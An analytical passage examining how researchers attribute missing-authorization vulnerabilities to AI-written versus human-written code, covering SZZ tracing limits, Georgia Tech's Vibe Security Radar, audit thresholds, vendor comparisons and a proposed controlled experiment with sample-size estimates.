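`git blame` needs an old line to start from, and the repair of a missing check may not supply one. Here are two repairs of the invoice endpoint, with removed lines marked by a minus and added lines by a plus:

```diff
 # repair A: change the query
-    return db.one("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", id)
+    return db.one("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND account_id = ?",
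+                  id, current_user.account_id)

 # repair B: add a check above it
+    require_owner(id, current_user)
     return db.one("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", id)
```

Both repairs stop Bob from reading Alice's invoice. Repair A replaces a line, so `git blame` can find a commit that may have introduced the flaw. Repair B only adds a line, and *PR-SZZ* (2022) notes that SZZ can't trace such a fix because no line in the history is responsible for it. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, uses the term "ghost commit" for cases like this. Whether a study can trace the flaw therefore depends on the coding style of whoever repaired it.

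The fix may also be in another file. An owner could fix the invoice flaw by enabling row-level security in a new SQL file, which has no history. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) examines 1,174 links between a fix and its cause that SZZ couldn't recover. The main reason was that the fix and the cause were in different files, and in 367 cases they were in different directories.

One workaround is to trace the lines around the missing one. *PR-SZZ* describes tracing every line of the surrounding block, and *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) suggests tracing lines that use the same variable. For repair B, either approach would lead to the query. But *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that SZZ can blame commits that only reformatted code. If Alice wrote the query and an agent later tidied the file, SZZ could attribute the flaw to the agent.

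A perfect trace of the query could still lead to the wrong commit. Suppose the billing service has this history:

| Commit | Author | Change | Can Bob read Alice's invoice afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | adds `GET /invoices/{id}` for her own use | no, because Bob has no account |
| 2 | AI agent | lets customers sign up | yes |
| 3 | AI agent | reformats the file | yes |
| 4 | Alice | adds the ownership check (repair B) | no |

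Plain SZZ doesn't identify any commit as the source of the flaw here. Running blame on the query leads to commit 3, or to commit 1 if formatting changes are ignored. Replaying Bob's request on each version would instead identify commit 2, because that is the first version in which the server answers a request that the policy forbids. Commit 2 made the invoices private but didn't change the endpoint that returns them.

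Commit 2 is the most plausible cause, because the application was safe before it and unsafe after it. But one could reasonably argue that Alice should have written the check in the first place. The Common Weakness Enumeration's *CWE-862 Missing Authorization* describes the flaw as an omission at the design stage, which is hard to trace to a particular commit.

Sometimes no commit caused the flaw. If the housing cooperative's members vote to make their bills private and nobody changes the code, the flaw begins with the vote. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* includes 45 bugs that no code change caused.

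A study can handle this by recording who wrote the commit that created the endpoint and who wrote the one that made its data private. If an AI wrote both, the attribution is the same whichever commit the study chooses. If an AI wrote only one, the study should count the case separately as mixed.

### The Vibe Security Radar

The best-known attempt to trace published vulnerabilities to AI tools is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which covers disclosures since May 2025. Its software collects security advisories, looks for the commit that fixed each flaw and runs an SZZ-style `git blame` on the files that a language model selects as relevant. It checks the commits this identifies for signatures of 40 AI tools. A language model then reads each commit with such a signature and assesses whether it introduced the flaw. The project's method description lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as this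 model, but its dashboard lists GPT-5.4 as the verifier of the ten latest cases, so the description may be out of date.

By 24 March 2026 the Radar listed 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI, 43 of them high or critical in severity. The monthly counts for 2026 were 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

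The 78 confirmed cases are a lower bound, so dividing them by the 46,831 advisories scanned doesn't show that AI causes 0.17% of vulnerabilities. The software found a fix for only 24% of the advisories and couldn't trace the others. Even where it found a fix, an unsigned commit could be an AI's. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, describes the confirmed cases, then 74, as a lower bound and not a ratio in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*.

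Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that he estimated the true number to be five to ten times higher, roughly 400 to 700. His example in The Register is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. He thinks its developers vibe-coded much of it, but most of the AI traces are gone and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI introduced all 300 flaws, the Radar detected about one in fifteen. But one heavily vibe-coded project can't establish the figure for all open-source software, so 400 to 700 is best treated as an informed guess.

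The rise from 6 to 35 in two months may have happened because more developers were using tools that sign their commits, or because people were reporting more flaws of every kind, so it doesn't show that AI-written code got worse. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories published in 2026 by 23 September, while each of the previous three years had between 3,376 and 3,693. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview.

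The Radar's published totals don't cover that surge. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, written after mid-July 2026, still gives a total of 78 vulnerabilities, with coverage ending on 24 March.

The dashboard doesn't state how many of the 78 are authorization flaws. Of the ten latest entries, three concern authorization or privileges:

- In an application called MyTube, a visitor could become an administrator by registering a passkey.
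- OpenClaw compared a caller's display name with a list of permitted IDs, so anyone could get in by changing their name to one of those IDs.
- OpenClaw let everyone in if the list of permitted users was empty.

Both OpenClaw flaws involve a check that exists but is wrong, so at most one of the ten entries is a missing check in the narrow sense. Ten recent entries are a poor sample, especially since five of them come from OpenClaw. The method may also undercount missing checks in particular, because many authorization fixes only add lines, and the project's description doesn't explain how the software handles such fixes.

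### The 90% rule

Deng and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in their audit by including only applications where AI wrote the first commit and at least 90% of both commits and lines. When an AI wrote nearly all of an application, it usually doesn't matter which of two commits is blamed for a flaw.

They chose a 90% threshold after looking at the code. Projects below that level still contained substantial logic written by people, while a higher threshold would have excluded projects whose owners had only edited the documentation or updated a dependency. About a quarter of the repositories that reached this step passed.

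The rule selects owners who left the work to the agent, and projects that were built quickly, with a median of 8.4 days from first to last commit. The commit threshold probably excludes a larger number of careful owners than the line threshold does, because an ownership check may need only one line. In a project with 25 commits, an owner who fixed three endpoints by hand, with one commit each, would be excluded, while an owner who asked the agent for the same fixes would stay in the sample.

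The rule also depends on signatures. A project couldn't qualify if its owner had removed them, as seems to have happened with OpenClaw. And if a person edits a file and then has Claude Code commit it, the signature covers the person's lines too.

In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases. The audit's findings may therefore apply to a sizeable group of their users, but they don't show what a person would have written instead.

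### OWASP's 3.74% and the audit's 64%

The human baseline nearest to hand is OWASP's figure for broken access control, 3.74% of tested applications. The audit's 64% is 17 times as high. Deng and colleagues' results for other categories show why the two can't be compared directly:

| Category | Applications in the audit | OWASP's figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 64.0% | 3.74% | 17 |
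| Injection | 54.0% | 3.08% | 18 |
| Authentication failures | 51.5% | 2.92% | 18 |
| Cryptographic failures | 36.5% | 3.80% | 10 |
| Supply chain failures | 28.0% | 5.72% | 5 |
| Data integrity failures | 6.0% | 2.75% | 2 |

The audit's figure is higher in all ten OWASP categories, including the four not shown here. The ratios probably don't measure the effect of AI. If they did, AI would compare slightly worse with people at preventing injection than at access control, which is hard to believe because Tenzai and Theori found little or no injection in small AI-written applications.

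Much of the gap more likely exists because the audit's repeated AI reviews detected more flaws than the methods behind OWASP's donated data. OWASP's figure may also be an average over single weaknesses, as the previous section explained. The applications differ too, because a company that pays for security testing probably isn't much like the owner of an eight-day project on GitHub. The 17 reflects all these differences as well as any effect of AI.

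### CodeRabbit's comparison

For *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, used the same detector on AI and human code. It examined 470 pull requests from open-source projects, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. It counted 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group and 6.45 in the human group.

CodeRabbit's own summary reports that security issues were "up to 2.74×" higher and names insecure object references as one of the most prominent patterns, but it gives no ratio for them. The full report is available only through a form on CodeRabbit's site. *The 2.74× Problem* (Patel, 2025), published by the security company Pixee, gives a ratio of 1.91 for insecure object references and says the 2.74 figure is for cross-site scripting. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* also reports that insecure object references appeared almost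 twice as often, and puts security issues overall at about 1.5 times the human rate.

The 1.91 ratio is the most direct comparison so far between AI and human code on this flaw, but it compares averages per pull request. If the AI pull requests contained about twice as much code, the rate per line would be the same in both groups. The AI group had 1.7 times as many issues of every kind, including formatting, so pull request size could explain much of the 1.91 ratio. CodeRabbit doesn't mention adjusting for size in the summary.

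The summary also omits the number of insecure object references found. Suppose there were 4 in the 150 human pull requests and 16 in the 320 AI ones, a ratio close to 1.91. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 5.6, so the human rate could easily be higher. With ten times as many findings, the interval would be about 1.3 to 2.7. CodeRabbit reports statistically significant differences in issue patterns, but that doesn't establish a significant difference for this flaw.

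Mislabelled pull requests, on the other hand, would probably make the ratio too low. CodeRabbit assumed that pull requests without signs of AI were human and acknowledges that some may not have been. Let R be the true ratio and c the share of the "human" group that is really AI work. If that work is as flawed as the rest of the AI code, then:

measured ratio = R / (cR + 1 − c)

With c = 20%, a measured ratio of 1.91 would mean a true ratio of about 2.5.

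### Other comparisons with human code

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) matched human and agent code more closely, by taking human pull requests only from projects that also had pull requests by agents, and from the same seven months. It found a suspicious security pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, an odds ratio of 0.63 in the agents' favour.

His result doesn't contradict the 1.91, because none of the eight kinds of weakness he searched for concerns authorization. The agent and human pull requests are also imperfectly matched by project and size. Only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from the projects that supplied the human ones, and the security comparison seems to include the rest. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the median human one, and 9.5% of the Claude Code pull requests that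 Kraishan analysed contained a suspicious pattern.

In contrast, *SWE-chat* found that vibe-coded commits introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written only by people. But it used Semgrep to detect them, and Semgrep found none of the 30 access-control flaws in Duarte and colleagues' test, so the vulnerabilities counted probably include very few missing ownership checks.

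Even for a single weakness, studies can disagree about whether AI or human code is worse. Kraishan found hardcoded credentials in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones, but *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports 784 instances in human-written Java code and 5,199 in code by one of the models tested. A general claim that AI code is more or less secure than human code is therefore weak evidence about authorization.

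The tasks people give AI are another source of bias. According to *AI Code in the Wild*, AI-written code is concentrated in tests, documentation and other routine parts of large projects, while people still write most of the core logic. An agent that mostly writes tests has far fewer chances to omit an ownership check than one that writes every endpoint of a vibe-coded application.

| Comparison | Task | Size | Review before release | Detector | Result for authorization |
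|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues' audit against OWASP | different applications | not controlled | not controlled | different | 64% against 3.74%, not comparable |
| CodeRabbit | different changes | no adjustment described | not controlled | same | a ratio of 1.91, reported second-hand |
| Kraishan | different changes, partly in the same projects | checked separately for small and large changes | no data for the human group | same | none |

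Unlike these comparisons, Liu and colleagues' study of access-control repairs gave people and AI the same task. In it, 11% of the maintainers' repairs failed a test, while 23% of the models' usable repairs enforced a wrong or incomplete rule. This suggests that people did better, but the models varied in ability, and the maintainers' repairs had been through their projects' release process. The study also concerns repairs, where the need for a check was already known, whereas someone building a new application has to notice that need themselves.

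SusVibes can't provide a human baseline either, because the original human version of every feature was vulnerable.

### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test would give people and AI agents the same specifications. For each specification, the researchers would write an access policy in advance and fix the endpoints, as BaxBench does. Half of each group would get the policy, and the other half only a plain request for the application. This would distinguish forgetting that a check is needed from failing to write it correctly.

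All groups would use the same framework and have the same chance to test and revise their code. One group of people would work without AI, and another could work with it, since many professionals now do. Before testing, someone would remove names, comments and commit histories from the code so that the testers would not know who had written which build. The testers would send the same requests from several accounts and compare the replies with the policy. The result would be the share of required checks missing in each group, compared within each specification.

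The right human comparison depends on who would use the AI. Experienced web developers are the right comparison for a company considering handing their work to an agent. They are less suitable for judging vibe coding by people who can't program, because many of those people would have no application at all without AI.

The number of builds such a study would need depends on how much the omission rates differ. Suppose people omit 5% of the required checks and agents omit 10%. If the checks were independent, researchers would need about 430 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. But omissions cluster within builds, which increases the required sample. With 20 checks per build and a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between checks in the same build, the sample must be 4.8 times as large (the design effect), so each group needs about 2,070 checks, or 104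 builds. If agents omitted 20% instead, 18 builds per group would be enough.

An agent can generate 104 builds cheaply, but paying developers to write that many would be expensive. Smaller builds would lower the cost. With five checks each, the design effect falls to 1.8 and each group needs about 155 builds, with fewer than half as many checks to write in total. However, builds this small can't test Theori's claim that AI starts to omit checks as applications grow.

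A cheaper but weaker option is to run Deng and colleagues' audit on human-written applications published before AI coding tools existed, matched by size and number of required checks. The auditors would need early versions of the code, because years of repairs would make later versions look better than the applications were when new.
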